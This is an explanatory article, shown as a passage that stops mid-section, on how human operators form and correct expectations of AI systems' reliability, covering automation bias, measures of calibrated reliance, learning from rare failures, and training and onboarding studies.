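# Correcting what operators expect of AI systems: training, user feedback and interface redesign

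## What can go wrong between an operator and an AI system?

Many AI systems work with a person who has the final say. Software marks a patch on a scan, and a radiologist decides whether it matters. A driver-assistance system steers while the driver watches the road. An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal with little or no human input between them, while somebody checks on it from time to time. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or can overrule the system during the task.

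An operator and an AI system often don't make up for each other's mistakes as hoped. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The usual explanation is partly that operators stop checking the system's output.

Every operator has a mental model of the system, a working idea of how it behaves, including when it succeeds and when it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reduces this to a function, m: x → {T, F}, which returns T if the person trusts the system to get input x right and F if not. Real mental models are patchier, since people build them from limited contact with the system. But the definition is still useful because it focuses on which cases the system can handle rather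 than on how good it is overall.

An expectation is calibrated when it matches the system's real reliability in the situation at hand. When it doesn't, two errors become likely. Over-reliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the same definitions. It calls reliance appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

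### A classifier that is weaker at night

Suppose an operator sorts 100 photographs with the help of an image classifier, software that assigns each one to a category.

| Correct answers | Day (80 images) | Night (20 images) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Operator alone | 68 | 16 | 84 |

The operator can combine these two sources in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal.

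| Policy | Correct out of 100 | Right outputs used (of 90) | Wrong outputs used (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the classifier | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Never use it | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Rely on it only by day | 94 | 78 | 2 |
| Rely on it only at night | 80 | 12 | 8 |

An operator who is right 84% of the time alone, and knows only that the classifier is right 90% of the time, does best to accept all its answers and score 90%. An operator who also knows that the classifier's accuracy drops to 60% at night can score 94% by overriding it then. One who has the pattern backwards, and trusts the classifier only at night, scores 80%, which is worse than working without it. The improvement from 90% to 94% comes entirely from knowing where the classifier fails. Night images are a failure region, a recognisable class of cases in which the system errs more often than usual.

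Overruling the system in a failure region helps only if the operator is more accurate there. In this example, the operator gains at night by classifying 16 images correctly, compared with the classifier's 12. If the operator got only 10 right alone, it would still be better to follow the classifier, despite its weaker performance at night. An operator who could spot individual errors, and not just risky conditions, would get more than 94 right.

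There is some evidence that operators use an AI better when they understand when it fails. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study from the American research programme on explainable AI in which researchers deliberately planted failures in an AI that fought simulated battles. In certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the AI had an odd number of Marines, it stopped attacking and only moved towards the enemy. Participants with better mental models of the AI made better choices about when to use it. They also worked around its faults while it was running. For example, someone who understood the quadrant rule could use their own units to draw the enemy out of that corner.

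*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. An operator who thinks this way would see a system work well by day and expect it to work well at night too.

### Automation bias

Wrong expectations would do less damage if operators checked every output. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Over-reliance is the act of accepting a wrong output, which can be counted, and one can occur without the other. For example, an operator who studies a dark photograph carefully and reaches the same wrong answer as the classifier has accepted a wrong output without automation bias.

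*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator doesn't act because no alert came. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong instruction. Suppose a classifier flags photographs of damaged power lines. The operator makes an error of omission if the classifier misses a damaged line and the operator never opens the photograph, and an error of commission if it flags a sound line and the operator sends out a repair crew. Errors of omission are probably harder to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check.

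Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that older research found both forms in aviation and monitoring tasks, and that newer studies find automation bias in AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. In one experiment the report cites, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already held a favourable view of AI. People can also be biased against automation, and Kahn and colleagues include one accident in which this bias caused the harm.

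### The same mistake from two causes

An operator may accept a wrong output because of a wrong belief about the system's general behaviour or because of an interface problem. An interface problem is a feature of the display, alerts or controls that leads a competent operator to misread the system or act wrongly. For example, two operators might accept the same wrong label on the same night photograph. The first believes that the classifier works as well in the dark as by day. The second knows that it doesn't, but the software brightens every thumbnail, so the photograph looks as if someone took it at noon. In both cases, the log contains the same entry, which records only that the operator accepted a wrong output.

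Kahn and colleagues make much the same distinction. They classify the gap between what drivers think an assistance system can do and what it can actually do as a user problem. They classify badly designed cockpit interfaces, which can cause even highly trained pilots to make mistakes, as a technical design problem.

A short test helps to tell the causes apart. Away from the screen, an investigator describes a kind of case to the operator, asks what the system will do with it, and compares the answer with the system's record. If the answer is wrong, the operator has a belief that needs correcting, but if the operator predicts correctly and still makes mistakes at the screen, the designers have reason to examine the interface. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) concluded only that prediction tasks combined with interviews "hold promise" for studying mental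 models. The interview is still worth including because people can predict correctly for a bad reason.

The wording of a question can hide whether an operator knows about a classifier's weakness. The classifier gets 12 of 20 night photographs right, so even a perfectly informed operator should answer yes when asked whether it will get a particular one right. Asking how many of twenty it will get right shows whether the operator expects these errors. A set of test cases in everyday proportions causes a similar problem, because someone who knows nothing about the classifier can answer "right" every time and be correct on 90 of the 100 images.

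The test can mislead in both directions. When an operator predicts correctly, the interface isn't necessarily at fault, because the operator may have been short of time or may work under rules that reward speed. Kahn and colleagues treat the organisation, with its policies and training, as a source of automation bias separate from the user and the design, and they note that stress and workload can worsen it. The interface may also be the cause of a wrong prediction, since an operator who has spent a year seeing "90% accurate" beside every photograph, whether taken by day or at night, may well repeat that figure in the interview.

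### How to measure calibration

The basic measurement counts how often the operator accepts right outputs and how often the operator accepts wrong ones. A well-calibrated operator accepts right outputs much more often than wrong ones. Final accuracy can't replace these two counts, as the experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows.

In one study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, or a written explanation, or all of these together. People who saw everything were more accurate than those who saw only the overall verdict (66.9% against 61.8%). They followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%), but they also followed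 wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%).

So participants had mostly become more likely to agree with the advice. Because the advice was right three times in four, agreeing more often raised scores whether or not anyone had learned to spot errors. A participant who accepted everything would have scored 75%, above the average of every group in the study. The fall in overruling across the four groups was small enough to be chance, but when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups to isolate the effect of the separate verdicts, they found a statistically significant drop, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

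Counting how often operators accept a system's advice can overstate their reliance on it, because an operator who had already reached the same answer didn't rely on the system. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore give their own answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Each of these can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. Two kinds are especially informative because they show how often people switched when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

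*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also measures acceptance only in cases where the operator initially disagreed with the system. When the data don't include first answers, it estimates acceptance by using a control group that worked without AI. The share of the control group that disagreed with the system is used to estimate how many decisions could have changed, and the difference between the two groups' decisions is used to estimate how many did. This is a workable substitute, but it describes groups and can't identify the individual operators who need help.

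*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two other common measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the system's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards the system's answer on a continuous scale. Both measure how much people rely on the system, but they can't show whether people should have relied on it unless researchers calculate them separately for right and wrong outputs.

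The second measurement compares the operator's predictions with the system's record separately for each class of case. Suppose an operator expects the classifier to get 72 of 80 day images and 18 of 20 night images right, and it actually gets 78 and 12 right. The expected total of 90 is correct, but the operator's expectation is 7.5 percentage points too low for day images and 30 points too high for night images. An operator who acts on these expectations will accept night labels that should be checked.

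Asking people how much they trust the system is quicker, and many researchers do so. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that, of 65 papers, about 40% measured trust as a reported belief, about 26% through behaviour, and about 20% through both. But trust ratings and reliability figures use different scales, so it is hard to tell whether an operator who gives the classifier 5 out of 7 trusts it too much if it is right 90% of the time. Some experimenters avoid this problem by changing the system's reliability and checking whether trust changes with it. However, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, trust can move in the right direction and still be far too low.

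A single rating also can't capture the difference between day and night, and it may not match what people do. Raees and Papangelis note that a person can report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them, or have to rely on one they distrust. Questionnaires are still useful, because people rely on systems for reasons other than trust, and Mehrotra and colleagues think questionnaires capture the belief itself with more nuance than behaviour does. Ratings can therefore help to explain a pattern of acceptance once somebody has counted how often people accept a system's output.

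### Which remedy for which cause

Training addresses wrong beliefs by giving operators practice with the system's successes and failures, so that their expectations move closer to its actual record. Redesign addresses interface problems by changing what operators see and what the controls let them do. Neither can replace the other. Teaching operators about the system's failures on night photographs helps little if they can't tell which photographs were taken at night, and a clear "night" label doesn't help operators who think darkness makes no difference.

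Trying either remedy can still show that the other is needed. If operators can say after training that the classifier gets about 12 in 20 night images right, but they still accept the same wrong labels, ignorance no longer explains the mistake, though time pressure or the brightened thumbnail might. Errors that remain after good training can help a designer decide what to investigate.

Redesign can reveal wrong beliefs in a similar way. In the used-car experiment, people who saw that the photograph-based and specification-based verdicts agreed became more willing to accept the advice. The researchers had picked the listings so that the system was right 75% of the time whether the two verdicts agreed or not. The display showed the agreement accurately, but participants took it as a sign of correctness, which it wasn't in this set of listings. A tidier layout would not have corrected them,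 because they needed to learn how often the system is right when its parts agree, whether from a trainer or from a line of text on the screen.

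## What do operators learn from using a system, and what do they miss?

Operators can learn a good deal about an AI system by using it. They see an output, find out whether it was right, and assume that similar cases will turn out the same way. They use the resulting mental model to decide whether to check the next output. For example, an operator who keeps finding wrong labels on dark photographs will start to look at such photographs more closely.

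Operators should quickly learn to expect mistakes on night photographs from the classifier that gets only 12 in 20 of them right. If an operator finds out the correct answer each time, the chance of seeing no mistakes in the first five night photographs is about 8% (0.6⁵). These failures are frequent and visible, and they follow an obvious pattern. Operators learn much less from experience when any of these conditions is missing.

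### Which error patterns people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with a game set on an assembly line. Online workers decided whether each passing object was defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a "compute" button, which neither earned nor cost them anything. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Because one wrong acceptance cancels the earnings from four right ones, accepting Marvin's advice pays on average only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

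In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. The worker then lost money on small blue circles, began overriding Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a red one before overriding Marvin on all small circles. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45. A rule with two features took the worker dozens of rounds to learn, even with immediate feedback on every decision.

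Scores fell when Marvin's errors followed two separate rules, and they generally fell as the objects had more visible features. Learning was also harder when the errors were partly random. Workers still improved over time when Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on other objects. But when it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers choosing the better action stayed close to half.

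The payments may partly explain that last result. In cases outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents each time if Marvin was always right, but an average of only 1 cent if it was wrong 15% of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Workers who overrode everything therefore lost very little. Bansal and colleagues also hired only 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. They may have excluded some honest participants who never worked out the pattern, so the published learning curves may overstate how well workers learned.

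A system that makes errors on both sides of the rule is probably more realistic. The photograph classifier, for instance, misclassifies about 40% of night images and about 2.5% of day images. There is still little research on the subject, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI errors.

A newer experiment with a generative tool suggests that people learn something about how often a system fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. They guessed each time whether it would succeed, and then saw a summary of its results. Afterwards they bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after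 three errors and 21 cents after five.

The bids moved in the right direction, but not far. A risk-neutral person who expected the same success rate to continue would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, and doubts about doing this well could explain why the bids were low. Such doubts less easily explain why the bids differed so little.

Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice. But average bids can't show whether participants learned which diagrams the tool got wrong, and an operator needs to know that to decide when to check.

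### Failures that are too rare to meet

Suppose a system fails at random, on average once in 200 uses, and the operator notices every failure. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is 0.995ⁿ.

| Uses | No failure seen | One failure seen | Two or more seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 20% | 3% |
| 100 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 300 | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| 600 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

(The figures are rounded.)

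After 50 uses, 78% of operators have not seen a failure, and after 300 uses, 22% still haven't. Those who have seen only one don't know much about it, because a single failure could have many causes. An operator can't look for what failures have in common without seeing at least two, and fewer than half have seen that many after 300 uses.

A record with no failures is also weak evidence that the risk is small. If a system failed once in every 17 uses on average, about 5% of operators would see no failures in their first 50 uses. An operator with 50 good results therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 1 in 17, which is almost twelve times the real rate.

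The table assumes that the operator notices every failure, which is optimistic. If operators discover failures only by checking, and check a random one in ten outputs, they find a failure once in 2,000 uses on average, and 86% of them will have found none after 300 uses. Finding no failures can make it seem reasonable to check less, which makes an operator even less likely to find any and can lead to still less checking.

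If a system fails once in 200 uses, an operator who concludes that it never fails is wrong about its overall reliability by only half a percentage point. Whether that error matters depends on how bad a failure would be. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as having to do a check, and a check always catches it, then skipping the check is on average five times as bad as doing it, so the operator should check every time. A Tesla driver whose car has steered well for months can face much the same problem.

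### Limitations that drivers forget

Operators who are told about rare failures in advance may not remember what they were told. Some of the best evidence comes from research on adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) examines how drivers' ideas of the system change with use. The doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes the experiment in detail. The researchers divided 51 drivers into three groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system, one read a description that left out its problems, and one read a description that added problems that never occurred. All the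 drivers then used the same system on the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

As drivers used the system, their mental models all moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Those who hadn't read about the system's problems learned about them by running into them. The researchers also gave drivers a visual task to do while driving, assuming they would do less of it when they thought they might have to take over. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when risky situations arose, but drivers who had read nothing about the problems did so only after experiencing them once. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road that first encounter may cause an accident.

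Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers. It also rose, from a lower starting point, among those who had read about too many problems. It fell throughout among drivers whose description had left the problems out. All three groups used the same system on the same road, so trust probably fell in the last group because the failures surprised them.

The problems that never occurred tended to fade from drivers' mental models, and drivers were already less alert to them on the second drive. Forgetting them made the mental models more accurate in this experiment, because the problems weren't real, but drivers can forget real limitations in the same way. The thesis also covers an on-road study, published by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues as *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a car with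 adaptive cruise control along the same route ten times in two months. They learned quickly at first, and their learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. As in the other experiment, they tended to forget limitations they hadn't met on the road, even though they had read about them in the manual.

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 26 people, some of whom already used such a system. The users' mental models, or beliefs about the system, influenced how they reacted when it failed. The researchers found no such effect for trust, but with so few people they could easily have missed a modest one.

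### Use without feedback

The workers in the assembly-line game learned of their mistakes immediately, but many operators don't. A radiologist may learn only months later, or never, whether a patch on a scan was a tumour.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters when people talk to AI chatbots. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. Some had a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful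 one 48% of the time, so five conversations with a chatbot that was always wrong hadn't made them more sceptical of it.

Participants tended to rely heavily on the advice at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Feedback reduced their trust in bad advisers more than it increased their trust in good ones. This helps explain why using a system without feedback is risky, since nothing corrects an operator who starts out trusting the system too much.

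People who know a subject better may not notice more of an AI system's mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from AI models, teams that were good at answering questions weren't necessarily good at using the AI. They tended to judge its explanations by surface features such as quotations, although how well an explanation reflected the question's meaning was a better guide to whether the answer was correct. When a team had the wrong answer and one of the models gave the same answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time. The questions were hard, which probably made the results worse. Students in a trial run got 47% of them right, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two options.

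### When visible failures teach the wrong lesson

Frequent failures and quick feedback don't guarantee that operators will draw the right conclusion. In a study from *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, players of the game StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers had planted failures that made the AI perform badly in about a third of the attacks. Participants played without the AI, then with it, and then with it again after receiving explanations of its behaviour. The researchers found no evidence that participants' mental models or performance improved significantly without the explanations.

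Participants had plenty of failures to learn from, but they often misread them. Some decided that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others explained its behaviour in human terms, saying it was overwhelmed or scared of the big enemies. A few understood the correct explanation and still rejected it because no human would fail that way. They had all played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, and the AI opponents in commercial games nearly always behave as players expect. The planted failures were also hard to spot because some depended on a combination of conditions. Given the results of the assembly-line game, it isn't surprising that people struggled to discover such rules on their own.

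The finding shows that people can see a system fail many times and still misunderstand why. It doesn't prove that practice without explanations is useless, because a study can miss a modest improvement and the article leaves the full results to another publication.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates whether feedback changes a person's stated belief about an AI from how far the belief moves when it does change. More examples might help an operator who dismisses a failure as a fluke, but one who takes the failure seriously and blames the wrong thing may need someone to explain the cause.

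How people explain failures may also affect how much they learn. In *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, Villareale and Zhu (2021) watched people play a game in which they had to get a smart speaker to say a particular word without saying it themselves. Players who blamed their own question for a failure tended to discover more about how the speaker worked, probably because they tried new questions and saw how it responded. Those who blamed the speaker tended to keep asking questions that made sense to them. The study was small and preliminary, and blaming the question could be counterproductive when the system really is at fault.

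People can also conclude too much from a few bad failures. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed participants a simulated AI's answers to 60 made-up questions, along with its stated confidence in each. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the truth. For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. For another, it was a good guide for the first ten questions, then the AI gave five wrong answers with high confidence, and then its confidence was a good guide again for the last 45. The second group bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group.

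One confident mistake didn't reduce bets significantly, but three did. When the mistakes were all about mathematics, participants also bet less on trivia questions, and vice versa. Bets fell further for the kind of question that had gone wrong, so people had noticed the pattern but applied the lesson too widely. Some caution made sense, because participants couldn't know that the mistakes had ended. The sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, too short to show whether the distrust would last through weeks of ordinary use.

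### Starting with good habits

Some early guidance may help operators learn more from their own experience. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants made decisions about ships from their patterns of movement, with help from a machine-learning aid. People in such tasks usually gather too little evidence and seldom use automated help appropriately, so participants first had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid, and could then choose for themselves.

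Once they had a choice, participants collected less evidence and used the aid less often than before, but they still did better than in trials without the aid. This is encouraging, but a comparison with unaided trials doesn't show whether the improvement came from the early guidance, the aid itself or practice. Showing operators how well things can go also doesn't teach them where the system fails. Someone who has had only good results with an aid may even have less reason to look for its faults.

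Years of use are a poor measure of how well an operator knows a system. A better measure is how many failures of each kind the operator has seen, and whether anyone confirmed what went wrong. An operator who has classified 20 night photographs and learned the correct answers may know more about a classifier's weakness on such images than one who has accepted its labels on thousands. That knowledge can go out of date when the developer updates the model.

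Waiting for operators to learn about rare failures through experience is impractical. If a system fails on average once in 200 uses, each operator would need to use it about 950 times and check every output for 95% of them to see at least two failures. A trainer can show them two in an afternoon with seeded failures, which are errors deliberately included in training so that operators can encounter them safely.

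## How is training built to correct operators' expectations?

Seeded failures are useful only if they correct something operators get wrong. Operators who already check every night photograph gain little from training on night-time errors. So a trainer first compares what operators expect with what the system does and builds the lessons around the differences.

### Deciding what to teach

The trainer first asks operators, for each kind of case they can recognise, how many out of 20 the system will get right. The trainer then checks work records to see how often operators accept the system's output in practice. Asking operators to explain their estimates can also reveal kinds of case the trainer hadn't considered, such as photographs taken in fog.

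The trainer then runs the system on cases with known answers and counts the errors of each kind. The test cases must be ones the developer didn't use to build the system, since systems usually do better on cases they were built with. The trainer also needs enough cases. If the classifier gets 12 out of 20 night photographs right, its true accuracy at night could plausibly be anything from 39% to 78%, and 78% would be almost as good as operators working alone, who get about 80% right. With 120 right out of 200, the range shrinks to between 53% and 67%, and the trainer can teach operators about the weakness with more confidence.

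Lessons should first correct the expectations that lead to bad decisions, and some wrong expectations don't need a lesson. For example, an operator who expects the classifier to be 90% accurate by day is too pessimistic but still accepts its labels, since operators alone get only 85% right. Expecting 90% accuracy at night is much more harmful, because the operator then accepts too many wrong labels.

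### Finding regions with software

Counting errors by hand works if somebody already suspects that darkness matters. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find such patterns automatically and turn them into lessons.

The method needs two sets of human decisions. In the first, people do the task alone, which shows where they are more or less accurate than the AI. In the second, people do it with the AI but without training, which shows when they already use its answers.

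Software then converts each case into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. For photographs, the researchers used a model that puts images and text in the same numerical space, so photographs that are close together are likely to fit the same description. A region is everything within a certain distance of a central point. A case belongs to it if

‖w ∘ (z − c)‖ < γ

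where z is the case's embedding combined with the AI's output, c is the centre, γ is the radius, and w is a set of weights that make some of the numbers count for more than others. Each region has one piece of advice attached, which is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it.

The software looks for the region and advice with the largest gain:

gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the advice

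Suppose operators accept all of the classifier's labels. They make 8 mistakes on 20 night photographs and would make 4 if they ignored the classifier, so advice to ignore it at night has a gain of 4. Advice to use it by day has no gain, since they already do. But if operators ignored the classifier by day, advice to use it then would cut their mistakes on 80 daytime photographs from 12 to 2, a gain of 10. The method therefore looks for cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, which aren't always the cases where the AI is weak.

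To be teachable, a region must be neither too small nor too large, most of its cases must favour the same advice, and the gain must reach a minimum. In one test, the researchers required a region to cover between 1% and 20% of the data, with at least 80% of its cases favouring the same advice. Once the software has found a region, it searches for the next one on the assumption that people will follow the advice in the region already found.

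Trainees can't interpret a list of weights, so a language model then describes the region in words, using captions for 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside. The software checks the description by finding the case outside the region that fits it best and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds both cases to the model's input and has the model write a new description.

In the researchers' example, the region contains night-time photographs of highways with no cars. The first description mentions highways, night and weather, but not the absence of cars, because captions include cars only when they are present. The software then finds a photograph of a busy city street at night, which lies outside the region but resembles the description. After two revisions, the description refers to an "uncongested highway during the night".

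In an earlier study by Mozannar and other colleagues, trainees had to write their own descriptions of the regions. Only half described them accurately, and those who did performed significantly better afterwards. Giving trainees the description should help the other half, provided the description is correct.

The regions the software finds may not match the true pattern. The researchers also planted regions in simulated data to test whether the software would recover them. On road images, it scored 0.02 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and two of the three older methods scored slightly higher. On another measure, it did better than all three. A region can improve decisions without matching the true pattern, but a trainer would be wise to check every description against new cases before teaching it.

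### What happens in a lesson

A good set of examples covers both sides of a region's boundary. To teach that the classifier is weaker at night, the trainer shows night photographs that it gets wrong, night photographs that it gets right, and day photographs. If trainees saw only its mistakes at night, they might decide that it always fails in the dark. A few photographs taken at dusk help show where the problem begins.

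Before seeing the classifier's output for each photograph, trainees write down what label they expect and how likely it is to be right. After seeing an answer, people can easily feel they expected it all along, and a written prediction makes this harder. The predictions also give the trainer a record of each trainee's mental model, and predictions that many trainees get wrong can be useful to the interface's designers.

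Mozannar and colleagues don't have trainees predict first. Their trainees do the task with the AI's output already on the screen and can press a button to use its answer, so the experiments can't show whether predicting first would add anything.

Next, trainees find out whether they and the AI were each right, which requires an answer from an independent source. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a review of research on dangerous industries, suggests a similar calibration phase, in which users compare their own conclusions and the AI's recommendations with expert judgement.

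The trainer then explains the result. In Mozannar and colleagues' onboarding, trainees learn that the case belongs to a larger region. They see a description of the region, the advice, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of other examples. This explanation matters because people often misread failures, as the StarCraft II players did when they decided the AI was scared. After the last lesson, trainees repeat the ones they got wrong.

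Trainees also need practice in overruling the system with its real controls and in the time they would normally have. Rejecting a label on a worksheet is easier than finding the right menu and entering a correction with other photographs still to check. The exercise should include plenty of correct outputs, and trainees should lose marks for overruling them, because otherwise they can do well by rejecting everything.

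A final test uses new cases, because trainees could pass by remembering the training photographs, and gives no feedback until the end. The trainer measures trainees' calibration again, using both which outputs they accept and how they predict the system's accuracy on each kind of case. The test should also include a kind of case that no lesson mentioned, since people may apply a lesson about one weakness too widely.

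Trainees' confidence can't replace this test. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021) asked 35 people to label pictures as if they were training AI driving assistants. When participants chose which objects to label and drew boxes around them, they felt more comfortable with the resulting assistant and thought it more capable than one they hadn't helped to train. But the researchers didn't compare these opinions with how well any assistant performed, so the exercise may have raised participants' confidence without making their expectations more accurate.

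Training also has to be repeated when the system changes. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an association of specialists in how people work with technology, recommends that developers train operators in a system's abilities and limits, and retrain them after every software update. Elsewhere, HFES asks for retraining when an update affects the AI's behaviour or controls, which seems more practical. A trainer can rerun the test cases after each update and write new lessons only where the results have changed.

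Expectations can go out of date even if the software stays the same. If night photographs rise from 20% of the work in summer to 50% in winter, the classifier's overall accuracy falls from 90% to about 79%. Operators who learned only the overall figure will then overestimate the classifier's accuracy, while separate figures for day and night would still be correct.

### What the onboarding achieved

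Mozannar and colleagues tested their onboarding on two tasks. In the first, people looked at blurred road images and decided whether they contained a traffic light. An AI gave its answer, a confidence score and a box around any light it had found. The researchers used data from 25 people to find ten regions, then recruited 50 new people for each arm of the experiment. Each new person judged 20 images in every condition they took part in.

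The second task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. The AI, an older OpenAI language model called GPT-3.5, gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. The onboarding for this task had seven lessons.

| Average accuracy | Road images | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
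| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After the lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On road images, people who had taken the lessons were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than people who used the AI without lessons, a statistically significant difference. They also pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of images compared with 16.5% for people without lessons. Agreeing with the AI more often can't explain the whole improvement, because someone who accepted every answer would have scored about 79%.

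The comparison group also had some preparation, because everyone saw a "human-AI card", a one-page summary of what the AI did, where its training data came from, and the average accuracy of the AI and of people. The card for the road images also listed the AI's accuracy for several kinds of image, including 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. To know which of these two figures applies, a person must first find any traffic lights, which is the task itself. The figure for daytime or overcast weather (75%) is easier to use.

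It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group saw examples from regions that an older method had found and learned whether they and the AI were right, but received no descriptions or advice. They scored 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this to mean that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the improvement. However, the gap between this group and the fully trained one is only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so the descriptions may have contributed little.

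On the knowledge test, the lessons had no additional effect. The researchers suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its explanations sometimes showed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to be careful. Both reasons are plausible, though the study didn't test either. When an AI is much more accurate than its users, overruling it helps less often, since people who know that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one.

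On-screen advice didn't improve on the lessons in either task. On the knowledge test, people who received only the advice scored about five points lower than those who received neither advice nor lessons, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Written descriptions and first-use messages

Lessons take time to prepare, and a sentence on the screen might have some of the same effect. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements of how well an AI does on a particular kind of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They argue that these descriptions should be simple, help people decide what to do, and cover only common or serious problems, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

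In one study, 225 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI, and some had the AI plus descriptions for the 10 of their 30 cases that came from its weak areas. The AI's answers were simulated to be right on 40% of cases in one weak area and 20% in the other.

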